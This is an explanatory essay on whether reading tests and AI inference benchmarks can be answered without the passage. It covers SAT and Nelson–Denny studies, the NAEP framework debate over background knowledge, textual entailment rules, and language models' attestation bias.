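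Katz, Johnson and Pohl were more critical of the revised exam in *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* (1999). They gave students two parallel forms with and without the passages. As before, students without the passages did much better than chance, and their scores correlated strongly with SAT Verbal scores. The researchers also analyzed the items and judged more than 60% of them flawed.

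How serious it is that people can answer an item without the passage depends on the standard for a flaw. If beating chance is enough, then with 100 test-takers and five options, an item fails once about 28% answer it correctly, even though most people may still need the passage. Liang reports that Katz, Johnson and Pohl attributed the high scores to "outside knowledge", by which they meant knowledge of the topic, broader knowledge of the world, and skill with multiple-choice tests. Grouping these together helps show that people are using something other than the passage, but it hides a difference that matters to a reading test. Understanding a passage may require knowledge of the world, but not knowledge of how examiners write wrong options.

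In a 2012 experiment that Liang also describes, Sparfeldt and colleagues separated some of the routes by removing more than the passage. They gave 764 fourth graders items from an international reading test in three versions: complete, without the text, and with only the answer options. Pupils who saw only the options never beat chance, so the options alone did not reveal the answers. Pupils who saw both the questions and the options beat chance on an informational text but not on two stories. This difference is what one would expect if prior knowledge helped, since general knowledge is little use for working out what an invented character did. But the questions about the informational text may also have revealed more of its content.

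Studies of the Nelson–Denny Reading Test, which American colleges and clinics use with adolescents and adults, suggest a larger role for knowledge. The test takes its passages from high school and college texts. In *"Passageless" Administration of the Nelson–Denny Reading Comprehension Test* (2013), Ready, Chaudhry and colleagues gave 115 undergraduates the questions from both forms of the test without the passages. On the two forms, the students got 54% and 55% of the science questions right, but only 32% and 29% of the humanities questions. Ready and colleagues suggest that science courses may vary less between schools, so more students have met the same material.

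### How a passage-independent item can hide a reading disability

Clinicians use reading tests to diagnose individuals, which makes them more vulnerable to this problem than a college that compares thousands of applicants. In the Gray Oral Reading Test, a child reads short passages aloud and the examiner then reads out questions about them. Keenan and Betjemann studied the third edition in 2006. According to Ready and colleagues, people who had not seen the passages answered 56 of its 65 questions at above-chance rates, and about 16 of them with more than 75% accuracy. Children with a reading disability did as well as other children on the questions that could be answered without the passage, but worse on those that required it.

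A simplified calculation shows what this does to a total score. Suppose every child answers all 65 questions, and that both groups get 70% of the 56 passage-independent items right. On the other nine, typical readers get 80% right and children with a reading disability 40%. The expected totals are

typical reader: (0.7 × 56) + (0.8 × 9) = 46.4

child with a reading disability: (0.7 × 56) + (0.4 × 9) = 42.8

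The gap is 40 percentage points on the items that require reading, but less than 6 points on the whole test. A clinician who sees only the total could easily mistake the second child for an ordinary reader who did slightly worse than usual.

Keenan, Betjemann and Olson (2008) later looked for signs of this in a larger study, *Reading Comprehension Tests Vary in the Skills They Assess*, which gave several tests to 510 children aged 8 to 18. They measured how much of the variance in each test came from decoding, the skill of turning print into words, after accounting for listening comprehension. Decoding accounted for 34% of the variance in one test of single sentences and 32% in another that asks children to supply a missing word, but only 7.5% in the Gray Oral. They attribute the low figure partly to questions that can be answered without the passage and partly to the examiner's reading the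 questions aloud, so that a child who can barely decode may still do well.

The low figure doesn't prove this by itself. Decoding mattered even less on a test with long passages, where Keenan and colleagues think the surrounding story helped children work out difficult words. Their better evidence comes from the 2006 study, which included people who had read the Gray Oral passages. How easily people could answer the questions without reading was the best predictor of these readers' success, better than how accurately they had read the passages.

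The body that runs the American law school admission test has used Nelson–Denny scores in deciding who gets extra time. Coleman and colleagues gave the Nelson–Denny questions without the passages to 253 typical college students, who got between 44% and 47% right, where chance would give 20%. Another 26 students, who were at risk of a learning disability or attention disorder, got 41%. Ready and colleagues' undergraduates averaged 16 to 17 correct out of 38, about twice the chance level, and the 29 with a diagnosed learning disability did about as well as the rest.

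Verbal ability did make a difference. Students who scored above 120 on the verbal part of an intelligence test got 18 or 19 questions right without the passages, and those at 100 or below got 13 or 14. A bright student who reads badly may therefore have an advantage of about five marks, enough to make a disability harder to spot. Ready and colleagues didn't test the same students with the passages, so they can't say how much of that advantage remains in normal use. They also mention that weak readers may rely on prior knowledge more than others do, which would make the test least valid for the people it is supposed to identify.

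Lee, Godwin and Drieghe read the 44–47% figure more favourably, as a sign that the Nelson–Denny clearly measures more than general knowledge. If people either know an answer or guess, students knew the answers to only 30% to 34% of the questions without the passage, and would have needed to read it to answer the rest. This is reasonable reassurance about the test as a whole, but it is less help to a clinician, who has one person's score and doesn't know whether that person could answer 10% of the questions without reading or 50%.

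The fifth edition of the Gray Oral Reading Tests uses completely revised comprehension questions. PAR, which distributes the test, says that their open-ended format ensures that they depend on the passage, and that studies of the items confirm this. The studies are a better reason for confidence than the format, because a child who already knows the answer can supply it without the passage, even when there are no options to give it away. Charland and colleagues reported in 2017 that 39 undergraduates could answer some open-ended questions from another reading test without its passages. However, the chance level for an open-ended question is close to zero, so scoring above it is not difficult.

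Royer and Cunningham had warned in 1978 that most reading tests suited prediction much better than diagnosis. Future reading will draw on both skill and knowledge, so a score that mixes them can predict it well. But if a pupil scores 45 in the autumn and 60 in the summer, nobody can tell from the scores whether the pupil reads better or just knows more. Royer and Cunningham were mainly concerned about low scores, and thought a high score showed that a pupil had mastered reading skills. The Gray Oral results suggest that high scores don't reliably show this.

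### Which routes could a reading test accept?

Exploiting flaws in the options is the easiest strategy to rule out as part of reading. A student who picks an option because it is longer than the others is using test-wiseness, which no plausible account of reading includes. It is harder to say whether judging an option's plausibility is part of reading. Someone who rejects an option because it says that medieval monks used telephones is applying knowledge of history, and readers also apply such knowledge when they notice that they have misunderstood a sentence.

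Royer and Cunningham argue that comprehension always involves prior knowledge. One of their examples, taken from Bransford and McCarrell, is the sentence "The haystack was important because the cloth ripped." Most people know all the words but are baffled until they think of a parachute. Testers can hardly object to knowledge that helps someone interpret a text in this way, but they can object to knowledge that makes the text unnecessary, which is the kind that no-passage experiments detect. The two are hard to separate because the same fact can help a reader interpret the text for one question and make the text unnecessary for another.

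Inference from the other questions is the hardest case. If the construct is the ability to draw conclusions from written material, the students in Powers and Wilson's study were using that ability, since they had to read the questions closely and combine what they learned. But if the score is supposed to show that someone can follow a passage of several hundred words, correct answers reached this way are poor evidence. The questions are short, and the question writer has already picked out the points that matter, which readers normally have to do themselves.

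SAT students can no longer draw on other questions about the same passage, apparently as a side effect of the exam's move to computers. Patterson, Ulrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Changes in SAT Reading Passage Length Change Student Performance?* that the paper exam had nine passages of 400 to 750 words with several questions each, whereas the digital one has 54 passages of 25 to 150 words with one question each.

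Among nearly 90,000 students who took both versions, reading and writing scores correlated at 0.87, compared with 0.89 for students who took the paper version twice. Removing the other questions evidently did little to change which students scored higher. Either few students had gained much from those questions when they could see the passage, or the students who had were also good at reading short passages.

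## Is background knowledge part of reading comprehension?

A pupil who has never heard of a yacht may misunderstand a news story about one on a reading test. Whether that shows a weakness in reading depends on how the test's makers define reading, which they usually decide in private. But in 2020 and 2021, a US government board argued about the definition in public while revising the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which samples of American pupils take every two years.

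NAEP produces average scores for the country, the states and some large city districts but, by law, none for individual pupils or schools. The National Assessment Governing Board, whose 26 members include governors, school officials and researchers, decides what the test covers through a framework, which defines what to measure and how. The Board asked a panel of 17 people, chaired by the reading researcher P. David Pearson, to draft a replacement for the 2004 reading framework. The drafts needed the Board's approval.

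### The proposed aids

Some NAEP passages already included explanations. The fourth-grade story "Five Boiled Eggs" had a short introduction to a character called Nasreddin Hodja, and pupils could click on the Turkish word "akche" to see its definition. Schwartz (2021) reports in *‘Nation’s Report Card’ Has a New Reading Framework* that the panel's early drafts relied much more on introductions, pop-ups and videos to give pupils background knowledge about what they would read.

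The National Assessment Governing Board's *Assessment Development Committee Agenda* (2021) includes a later draft with examples of aids for a story called *Hana Hashimoto, Sixth Violin*. One is a pop-up that explains "talent show", and another is a 15-second video of students playing stringed instruments, meant to interest pupils in the story. Every pupil would get the same aids, unlike accommodations such as Braille, which only some pupils receive.

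Gina Cervetti, a literacy researcher on the panel, told Schwartz that the aids would make NAEP a truer test of comprehension, because scores would depend more on how well pupils analyse information and follow the structure of a text, and less on what they already knew about the topic. She also argued that aids make a test more like ordinary reading, since people seldom read about something completely unfamiliar in isolation and can look up a word on their phones or ask someone.

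These arguments support some aids better than others. A pop-up definition does much the same job as a dictionary, so it fits both arguments. A video that introduces the topic to every pupil before they read may isolate reading skill fairly well, but few adults get such an introduction before they read the news. Ordinary readers also have to notice that they are missing something and decide to look it up.

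David Steiner, an education professor at Johns Hopkins University who was not on the panel, thought the aids would make the test less realistic. His example was "yacht". Many state tests avoid the word because poorer pupils may not have grown up around yachts. But it appears regularly in news, magazines and novels, and Steiner argued that it is reasonable to expect schools to teach it. If a test avoids or explains such words, it may not show that a pupil will struggle with adult reading.

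Other critics made similar points. An article from the Fordham Institute, an education think tank, asked whether NAEP would have to define "epitome", which had appeared in an eighth-grade passage in 2013. Loveless's *Major Changes Coming to the NAEP Reading Assessment* quotes an open letter from E. D. Hirsch, who has long campaigned for schools to teach more factual knowledge. Hirsch told the Board that the extra clues would make the test worse at predicting how well pupils read in the real world.

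In a memo to the Board, Grover Whitehurst, a Board member and former head of the federal education research institute, accused the panel of trying to define background knowledge "out of existence as a factor in reading comprehension". But Whitehurst didn't want the test to reward all knowledge, and proposed that items rely only on knowledge that most of the pupils taking the test share. An eighth-grade passage on climate change could mention melting icebergs without explaining what an iceberg is, but pupils shouldn't need to know how a glacier berg differs from other types.

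Whitehurst's standard is what pupils have had the chance to learn, while Steiner's is what adults need to know. Pupils who have never come across the word "yacht" might be excused for not knowing it under Whitehurst's standard, but under Steiner's they would still lack knowledge they need.

Pearson told Schwartz that people disagreed about what counts as real reading, and asked, "what kind of reading do we want to draw inferences about?" That seems the right question, because each side was describing reading that people really do. A student with a textbook, a teacher and a search engine gets plenty of help, while someone glancing through a newspaper on the bus may get none, or may not bother to look for it.

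### How much difference does knowledge make?

Neither side doubted that background knowledge matters. The best-known demonstration is *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text* (1988), in which Recht and Leslie divided 64 junior high school students into four equal groups by reading ability (good or poor) and knowledge of baseball (high or low). The students read an account of half an inning, then re-enacted it with figures, retold it, summarised it and picked out the most important sentences. Knowledge of baseball improved performance on every measure, for good and poor readers alike. Good readers who knew little about baseball did worse than poor readers who knew a lot.

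O'Reilly, Wang and Sabatini (2019), in *How Much Knowledge Is Too Little?*, looked for a point at which lack of knowledge becomes a barrier to comprehension. They tested 3,534 high school students on their knowledge of ecology, then gave them a reading test on the same topic. Below a threshold of about 59% on the knowledge test, students who knew more had only slightly better comprehension (a regression slope of 0.18). Above the threshold, the slope was 0.81. This is a correlation, so other differences between the students may explain some of the pattern. But it suggests that providing a few definitions might not help much when a student knows almost nothing about a topic.

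Such results can't tell us whether to count knowledge as part of reading. Suppose that pupils at two schools read equally well when they know the topic. On a passage about sailing, those who know something about boats answer 80% of the questions correctly and those who don't answer 50%. At the first school 90% of pupils know about boats, and at the second 40% do. The average scores are

first school: (0.9 × 80) + (0.1 × 50) = 77%

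second school: (0.4 × 80) + (0.6 × 50) = 62%

If an introduction supplied all the missing knowledge, both schools would score 80%. Cervetti could say that the introduction had removed a misleading gap of 15 percentage points between equally skilled readers, while Steiner could say that it had hidden a real gap in how well pupils understand what they will have to read as adults. If knowledge mattered twice as much, so that pupils who knew nothing about boats got only 20%, the gap without the introduction would be 30 points. The larger gap would strengthen both arguments, so it would not help us choose between them.

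Testing the aids themselves runs into the same problem. The Board's technical advisers, eight specialists in testing, explained how researchers evaluate an accommodation for pupils with a disability. In one common method, they fit an equation such as

score = a + b₁D + b₂A + b₃(D × A)

where D is 1 for a pupil with the disability and 0 otherwise, and A is 1 for a pupil who uses the accommodation. A positive b₃ is good news, because it means that the accommodation gives more help to the pupils it is for. The aids for NAEP were for everyone, so the advisers recommended looking first at the main effects, which include b₂, the aid's effect on scores in general. But both sides could expect b₂ to be positive. In Messick's terms, the aid might have removed irrelevant difficulty or added irrelevant easiness, and one needs a definition of the construct to know which.

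### Using knowledge with the passage or instead of it

The dispute was about knowledge that helps pupils understand a passage, not knowledge that lets them answer without it. Knowing that most of an iceberg is under water can do either. In one passage, a ship is about to pass thirty metres from an iceberg when the captain turns away, and pupils have to explain why the captain thought thirty metres was too close. A second passage states that about nine-tenths of an iceberg is under water, and pupils are asked how much of an iceberg is under water. The table gives invented percentages of correct answers to these two open-ended questions, depending on whether pupils have the passage and whether they already know that most of an iceberg is under water.

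| Question | Neither | Knowledge only | Passage only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why was thirty metres too close? | 0% | 5% | 25% | 85% |
| How much of an iceberg is under water? | 5% | 90% | 85% | 95% |

On the first question, knowledge adds 60 percentage points for students who have the passage and 5 for those who don't. On the second, it adds 10 points with the passage and 85 without it. No-passage experiments, like those on the SAT, detect only the second pattern. To detect the first, testers have to measure what students know and then give them the passage, as Recht and Leslie did. Knowing the rules of baseball helps a student follow an account of a half inning, but a student who hasn't read the account can't work out from the rules what happened. The ecology result is harder to interpret, since some of the students may have known the answers already.

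The people in the NAEP dispute disagreed about questions like the first one, but none of them wanted questions like the second. Cervetti's argument supports telling pupils about the hidden ice before they start, whereas Whitehurst would ask whether most pupils had a chance to learn about it.

### What the Board adopted

In May 2021, Whitehurst proposed 81 changes to the draft, and the Board's chair set up a working group to find a compromise. In a passage quoted by the National Education Policy Center, *Advances and Missed Opportunities* (Forzani, Afflerbach and colleagues, 2022), the panel's own account of the process, reports that four or five Board members had openly opposed the panel's draft. The Board unanimously approved the final version on August 5, 2021 (National Assessment Governing Board, *Governing Board Approves Reading Framework for the 2026 National Assessment*).

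The version of the National Assessment Governing Board's *NAEP Reading Assessment Framework* (2021) that went to a vote defines reading comprehension as "making meaning with text". It lists knowledge among the "personal resources" that readers use, along with language, motivation and basic reading skills. It also calls the essential role of knowledge in comprehension "not controversial".

This definition doesn't settle much. The April draft also listed knowledge as a resource, yet the technical advisers understood that draft to treat knowledge of a passage's topic as separate from comprehension, and unanimously supported leaving it out of the construct. The rules for writing items are more informative. Both versions bar items that test knowledge irrelevant to the kind of comprehension they target, but they illustrate the rule differently:

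- In the April draft, items should not ask readers to draw on knowledge of the topic or subject from outside the text, or on technical vocabulary or idioms.
- In the final text, pupils should not be able to answer items by "only drawing upon text-independent domain knowledge, without even reading the passage".

Read literally, the April example rules out the question about the captain, which requires an outside fact, and permits the one about how much ice is under water, which the passage answers. The final example does the reverse. It permits questions that require outside knowledge but rules out those that outside knowledge alone can answer. Textual entailment, a task in which a model judges whether one text follows from another, has a similar rule.

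The final rule doesn't specify how many pupils must be able to answer an item from memory before the item fails. It will also be hard to apply strictly, because NAEP takes nearly all its passages from published sources instead of commissioning them, and a published science article will contain facts that some pupils already know.

The Board kept the aids but limited them. Introductions to a topic must be in writing unless the original source included another format, such as a video. Pop-ups may define only obscure words, such as highly technical terms, and only when an item isn't testing the word. No aid may give away an answer. "Akche" could therefore still be defined, but "yacht" and "epitome" presumably could not.

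The Board chose something close to the existing test partly because one of the main uses of NAEP scores is to show whether American pupils read better or worse than they used to. The National Assessment Governing Board's *Status Report and Next Steps for NAEP Reading Framework update* (2021) says that the Board was now giving priority to this trend, even though its original instructions to the panel may not have done so explicitly. In the sailing example, if the two schools are the same size, adding the introduction raises their combined average from 69.5% to 80%. Reading would appear to have improved greatly, although the pupils hadn't changed.

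A teacher deciding what to do next would have more reason to want the aids. If a pupil does badly on the sailing passage without an introduction and well with one, the pupil probably needs more background knowledge. If the introduction makes no difference, the pupil may have trouble with reading itself, or the introduction may have been too short to help. NAEP can't give teachers this information about their own pupils, whatever aids it uses, because it doesn't report individual scores.

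Fourth and eighth graders took the first test based on the new framework in early 2026. Testing ended on March 20, according to the National Assessment Governing Board's *May 2026 General Session Minutes and Committee Reports* (2026), and the results are due in early 2027. Loveless points out that whether the compromise holds will depend on how the contractors who write the items interpret it.

Background knowledge may matter more in the new test, which reports separate scores for reading in literature, science and social studies. The framework's provisional targets give science and social studies a quarter of the test each in fourth grade and 30% each in eighth grade. The technical advisers thought that background knowledge threatened an unbiased measure of reading most clearly in science. NCES, the federal statistics agency that runs NAEP, plans a study to check that changes in scores reflect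 what students know and can do, rather than the new framework or the devices they used. Even if the scores pass that check, a rise in science reading scores could mean students have become better readers or have learned more science.

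## When may world knowledge support an inference from a text?

Under the rule that ended the NAEP dispute, pupils may use outside knowledge to help them use a passage, but not to replace it. AI researchers wrote a similar rule in 2009 for recognizing textual entailment (RTE), a task in which a system decides whether a short statement, the hypothesis H, follows from a text, T. Ido Dagan and colleagues, who organised the first RTE challenge in 2005, defined entailment loosely, saying that T entails H if people who read T would typically conclude that H is "most likely true".

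The organisers of the first Recognizing Textual Entailment challenge wanted one test for many kinds of language software, so they drew its items from seven tasks, including question answering and translation. They told annotators to accept an inference that was very probable but not certain. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) contrasts this standard with entailment in linguistics, where A entails B only if B is true in every situation in which A is true.

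A hypothesis could be true and still not count as entailed. One item in a later challenge has the text "Boris Becker is a former professional tennis player for Germany" and the hypothesis that Becker is a Wimbledon champion. Becker did win Wimbledon, but the correct label is "not entailed".

### The dispute over two names

Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005), in *Local Textual Inference*, welcomed the challenge as a way to test understanding of language separately from knowledge of the world. But they complained that the organisers had not made clear where one ended and the other began. Two of their examples were:

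- T mentions a farmer who was in contact with cows suffering from "BSE – the so-called mad cow disease". H states that bovine spongiform encephalopathy is another name for mad cow disease. The organisers marked H as true.
- T mentions that Kurt Cobain, the leader of the band Nirvana, gave meaning to "his 'Teen Spirit' coda". H states that "Smells Like Teen Spirit" is a song by Nirvana. The organisers marked H as false.

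In the first item, the reader has to know that BSE stands for bovine spongiform encephalopathy. It helps to know that this is a disease, since the letters could also mean the Bombay Stock Exchange or breast self-examination. In the second, the reader has to know that people often shorten the song's title to "Teen Spirit". Zaenen and colleagues asked why the organisers allowed one piece of knowledge and not the other. It is far from obvious that more people know the name of the disease, which would be one reason to treat the two differently.

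Zaenen and colleagues proposed to count as inferences from a text mainly what the author's words commit the author to. Someone who writes that Tony Hall arrived in Baghdad on Sunday night is committed to the claim that Hall was there that night. "Kerry didn't realize that Bush was right" commits its author to the claim that Bush was right, and "Some soldiers were killed" suggests that not all of them were. Zaenen and colleagues accepted that some world knowledge would still play a part, such as the calendar and stable facts like Baghdad being in Iraq. They wanted a more explicit definition of this permitted knowledge but didn't supply one.

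Zaenen and colleagues objected to another item because they thought it required specialised legal knowledge. Its text reports that female employees are suing Wal-Mart, claiming that the company kept them out of management because they were women, and its hypothesis is that Wal-Mart is being sued for sexual discrimination. Most newspaper readers would probably make this inference without hesitating.

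Christopher Manning, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought such ordinary judgments were the right standard. *Similarity between Units of Natural Language* (2022) quotes the criterion from his 2006 reply: "What a human would be happy to infer from a piece of text". The abstract of a talk he gave in Stanford's *Broad Area Colloquium For AI-Geometry-Graphics-Robotics-Vision* describes a system that draws conclusions as a person would, using whatever common sense it needs.

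The two sides wanted to measure different things. Zaenen and colleagues admitted that separating language from world knowledge was artificial, but thought researchers had to divide the problem into manageable pieces. Manning wanted a test of something people could use, and someone searching for discrimination cases doesn't care whether the software found the Wal-Mart story through semantics or knowledge of the law. Manning's criterion also makes labels easy to collect, because researchers can just ask people. But people sometimes infer things that don't follow, and they differ in what they know.

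### What a reader would be justified in inferring

In *Defining Textual Entailment*, Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018) tried to improve the definition of entailment by looking for counterexamples. Someone who reads "Lions are dangerous" could infer "I am reading something right now", but not from the claim about lions. The inference must therefore start from what the text asserts. "Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath" entails that Charles doesn't have ablutophobia, an extreme fear of bathing, although hardly any reader would think of it. Entailment therefore depends on whether readers would be justified in making the inference, not on whether they would make it.

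They also removed the reference to probability, so readers must be justified in inferring H itself, not just that H is probably true. If John has entered a million-ticket raffle, a reader can infer that he most likely lost, but the text doesn't entail that he did. This requirement is harder to reconcile with the official guidelines, which count "John paid for the book" as entailed by "John purchased the book" even though people can occasionally get a book without paying. A raffle ticket is probably more certain to lose than a buyer is to have paid, so probability alone can't explain the difference between the two cases.

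Korman and colleagues' last change makes the definition relative to a group of readers, G. T entails H for G if, typically, a member of G who reads T would be justified in inferring H from it. "Phil Rudd is from Tauranga" entails that Rudd is from New Zealand if G is New Zealanders, but not if G is people who have never heard of Tauranga. This helps explain the two disputed names, since vets and Nirvana fans might need different labels. Benchmark authors can also state which group they mean, though the definition doesn't determine which group they should choose.

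### Text and knowledge, but not knowledge alone

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began hosting the RTE challenges in 2008. NIST's *RTE-5 Main Task Guidelines* (2009) allow annotators to assume common knowledge, such as that a company has a CEO, but never to accept a hypothesis (H) from common knowledge alone. NIST's *5th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2009* (2009), the guidelines for a pilot task that year, contains the best-known wording of this rule: "Text and knowledge entail H, but knowledge alone cannot entail H."

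Let K be the reader's background knowledge, and let ⊨ mean "gives a reader good enough reason to infer". The rule then has two conditions:

T + K ⊨ H

K ⊭ H

The first item in this table adapts an example from Zaenen and colleagues, and the other two come from the 2009 guidelines.

| T | H | T + K ⊨ H? | K ⊨ H? | Entailed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tony Hall arrived in Baghdad on Sunday night. | Tony Hall was in Iraq on Sunday night. | Yes | No | Yes |
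| Mary criticized the proposal. | Mary rejected the proposal. | No | No | No |
| The recovery of a space capsule took place on the 30th anniversary of the first moon landing. | People first reached the moon in 1969. | Yes | Yes | No |

The third item resembles a reading question that pupils can answer without the passage. Most readers know that H is true, but they didn't learn it from T.

Taken literally, the rule means that no text can entail a well-known fact, even by stating it outright, because the second condition fails whatever T contains if H is already common knowledge. NIST's annotators didn't apply the rule this way. NIST's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011) repeats the rule but includes the hypothesis that Lance Armstrong is a Tour de France winner, which many readers already knew. The annotators marked it as entailed by a 2005 sentence that calls Armstrong a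 seven-time winner.

Limiting K to the knowledge that the inference uses would allow the Armstrong inference, which uses almost none, but it would also make any text entail every fact that the reader knows. For example, anyone who knows that people first reached the moon in 1969 can also accept the conditional "if T is true, people first reached the moon in 1969", at least in classical logic, where a conditional with a true conclusion is always true. The conditional doesn't entail H by itself, but together with T it does. The reader can construct such a conditional for any text and any known fact.

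A similar problem occurs in one of NIST's own worked examples. T states that global warming causes permafrost to shrink, and H states that ice is melting in the Arctic. The annotators marked H as entailed. The background knowledge they listed includes the claim that the permafrost "is shrinking because the ice contained in it is melting", with the Arctic as the location. That knowledge already implies H, so by the rule the answer should have been no. If they had instead written "permafrost shrinks only when the ice in it melts", the item would have satisfied the rule.

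A better test is to imagine a reader who has forgotten H, along with anything they believed only because of H, but who remembers everything else. T entails H if it gives this reader good reason to believe H again. The Armstrong sentence does, but the sentence about the capsule usually doesn't, although a space enthusiast who remembers that the recovery was in 1999 could subtract 30 and get the right year. So even this test has to specify a group of readers, as Korman and colleagues do.

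The test doesn't justify the 2005 labels either. A reader who knows what BSE stands for but has forgotten that it is mad cow disease can learn this from T. But a reader who knows the song's full title and has forgotten who recorded it could probably work that out from T too.

### Models that judged the hypothesis by itself

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* that language models often broke the "knowledge alone" rule. They tested the models on Levy/Holt, a dataset in which T and H are short statements about the same two things, such as "Geysers are common to New Zealand" and "Geysers are found in New Zealand". The test set had 1,784 pairs, half of them entailments.

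The researchers first asked each model whether the hypothesis H was true, false or unknown. They called H attested if the model judged it true, as a stand-in for checking whether the training data supported it. They then replaced the verb phrase in the text T with a random one that could apply to the same types of entities. For the hypothesis that George Bush is a politician from Texas, "was the Governor of Texas" became "resided in Texas". A model that relied on T should now almost always answer that H doesn't follow.

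All three models wrongly predicted entailment about twice as often when the hypothesis was attested (1.9 times for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B). GPT-3.5 did so for 41.3% of attested hypotheses and 18.8% of the others. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true lowered these rates only to 39.0% and 17.6%. The researchers checked the random premises by hand and found that 9.6% did entail the hypothesis by accident. This could explain the gap only if those cases were heavily concentrated among the attested hypotheses.

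McKenna and colleagues call this tendency attestation bias. They think inference should rest solely on general language understanding, which is close to the view of Zaenen and colleagues. But the bias is objectionable even under a looser construct. Manning would let a model use any common sense it needs to get from T to H, but these models often accepted H when T gave them no reason to.

The bias had a large effect on scores for the original pairs. On a scale where 0 is random and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on pairs where the right label agreed with attestation and 10.8 on pairs where it didn't. PaLM's score fell from 79.1 to 31.5 and LLaMA's from 65.5 to 8.1.

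Attestation was a weak shortcut on this dataset, though. The two groups of pairs were similar in size, so a model that answered "entailed" whenever it classified H as true would have got only 53% to 56% right, against 50% for guessing. One reason is that reversing a valid pair often gives an invalid one whose hypothesis is still true. For example, geysers are common to New Zealand, but that doesn't follow from the fact that they are found there.

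These models are now several generations old. The closest recent comparison is probably Wang and Song's 2026 experiment with famous names, in which one of the three models still filled gaps in the text from memory, but none used memory to override it. The gap-filling result is the relevant one here, because a random premise usually leaves H unsupported without contradicting it. It suggests that the tendency has narrowed but not disappeared, although labelling people's occupations is a different task from judging entailment.

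McKenna and colleagues found a second bias, toward predicting "entailed" when the verb phrase in H is more common than the one in T. This cue often gives the right answer because a specific word usually entails a more general one (sprinting entails running, but not the reverse), and general words tend to be more common. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that language models still rely on this cue, and that models trained on inference datasets do poorly on items where it gives the wrong answer.

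*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes use of attestation bias. One of its examples is "If lions are fed on hay, then lions eat hay", a valid inference that a biased model may reject because lions don't eat hay. The method has the model replace the lions and the hay to produce premises that it treats as true, such as "horses are fed on oats". The model then judges whether each new premise entails the matching hypothesis, here "horses eat oats", and the method averages its answers over about ten such pairs.

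If the original inference is valid and the new premises are true, the new hypotheses must be true, so the bias pushes the model towards the right answer. If the inference is invalid, some of the new hypotheses should be false and the average should fall. On the same scale as before, the method raised GPT-3.5's overall score from 23.9 to 35.5 and Llama 3's from 36.7 to 50.9.

It also narrowed GPT-3.5's score gap between pairs that agreed with attestation and pairs that didn't, from about 82 points to 46. Most of the narrowing came from a lower score on the pairs that agreed, which fell from 82.0 to 56.1, while the score on the other pairs rose from 0 to 10.0. Llama 3 gained more on the pairs that didn't agree, rising from 0 to 23.8, and lost less on the pairs that did.

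The construct determines whether this use of knowledge is legitimate. Suppose T states that a city is the capital of a country, and H that the city has an airport. Nearly every true example the model can produce will support the inference, so the method will tend to accept it. Accepting it seems fine under the NIST definition, since a reader would infer that the city most likely has an airport. Zaenen and colleagues would presumably reject the inference, because the meaning of "capital" doesn't involve airports.

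### What the guidelines left to annotators

The "knowledge alone" rule is enough to judge a model that ignores T. It helps less when T and K both contribute, because someone still has to decide whether together they make H likely enough. In one of NIST's examples, a news report quotes someone as saying that the trial of the novelist Orhan Pamuk "is expected to start on December 16", and H states that Pamuk went to court that day. Another article in the collection confirms that he did, but annotators had to set that aside and consider how often trials start on time. NIST concludes that H doesn't follow, because trial dates often change, though according to the guidelines, opinions may differ on how predictable such events are.

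Annotators also had to decide how much of H a reader needs to know just to understand T. The 2011 items came from news articles and relied on their context. In one sentence, a telescope in Hawaii first spotted "the moon", meaning the moon of the distant object 2003 UB313. The annotators decided that the sentence doesn't entail that 2003 UB313 has a moon, because a reader must already know about the moon to understand the phrase.

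Another sentence praises Londoners for staying calm during "the attacks", and the annotators decided that it does entail that an attack occurred in London. A reader needs context to identify those attacks too. The word "Londoners" suggests the place, which may explain the different label, but that's a fine distinction to expect other annotators to draw.

Annotators can also be wrong about the world. NIST's guidelines treat a receding glacier in Alaska's Kenai Fjords National Park as showing that ice is melting in the Arctic, and list "Alaska is in the Arctic" as the world knowledge needed. Only northern Alaska is in the Arctic, and the park is on the southern coast. A system that used the correct geography could have answered no and been marked wrong.

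Later datasets relied more on majority votes. For SNLI, as Poliak describes, crowd workers wrote hypotheses for photo captions. Several workers then checked each label in the development and test sets, and the majority decided the final label. This is close to Manning's criterion, and it produces a label without anyone having to specify which world knowledge is allowed. But a label that wins by one vote counts as much as a unanimous one, so a model can be marked wrong for an inference that nearly half of the annotators would have made.

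## What does it show when a model answers without the passage or the image?

In textual entailment, knowledge alone was not supposed to be enough to accept a hypothesis. Researchers can check whether a reading or image benchmark meets a similar standard by giving a model the questions without the passages or images, as testers did with SAT students. Models still do well on many benchmarks, but for different reasons. Some of these reasons would spoil any test, while others are a problem only if the test is meant to measure reading or vision.

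### Reading benchmarks without the passages

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, ran this check on five datasets, scrambling the passages or the questions instead of removing them. In the Children's Book Test, a model reads 20 sentences from a story and picks the missing word in the next sentence from ten candidates. When the missing word was a preposition, one model chose correctly 56.9% of the time without the story and 55.2% with it. An English speaker can complete "She put the cup ___ the table" without the story, so the preposition items test knowledge of English more than understanding of a story.

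Removing the passage lowered scores much more on two of the datasets. On CNN news articles, accuracy fell from 77.8% to 25.6%, perhaps because the dataset's makers had disguised all the names, so a model couldn't use what it had learned about particular people. On SQuAD, where the answer is always a phrase from the passage, a score for overlap with the right phrase fell from 79.1 to 4.0. Kaushik and Lipton recommended that anyone who publishes a reading dataset report such figures.

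A model's score without the passage needs to be compared with the score it could get by always giving the same reply. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, without the passage, four OLMo models correctly answered only 2% to 6% of SQuAD questions but 52% to 56% of those in SQuAD 2.0. SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, and the prompt let models reply "unanswerable", so a model could get many questions right by giving that reply every time.

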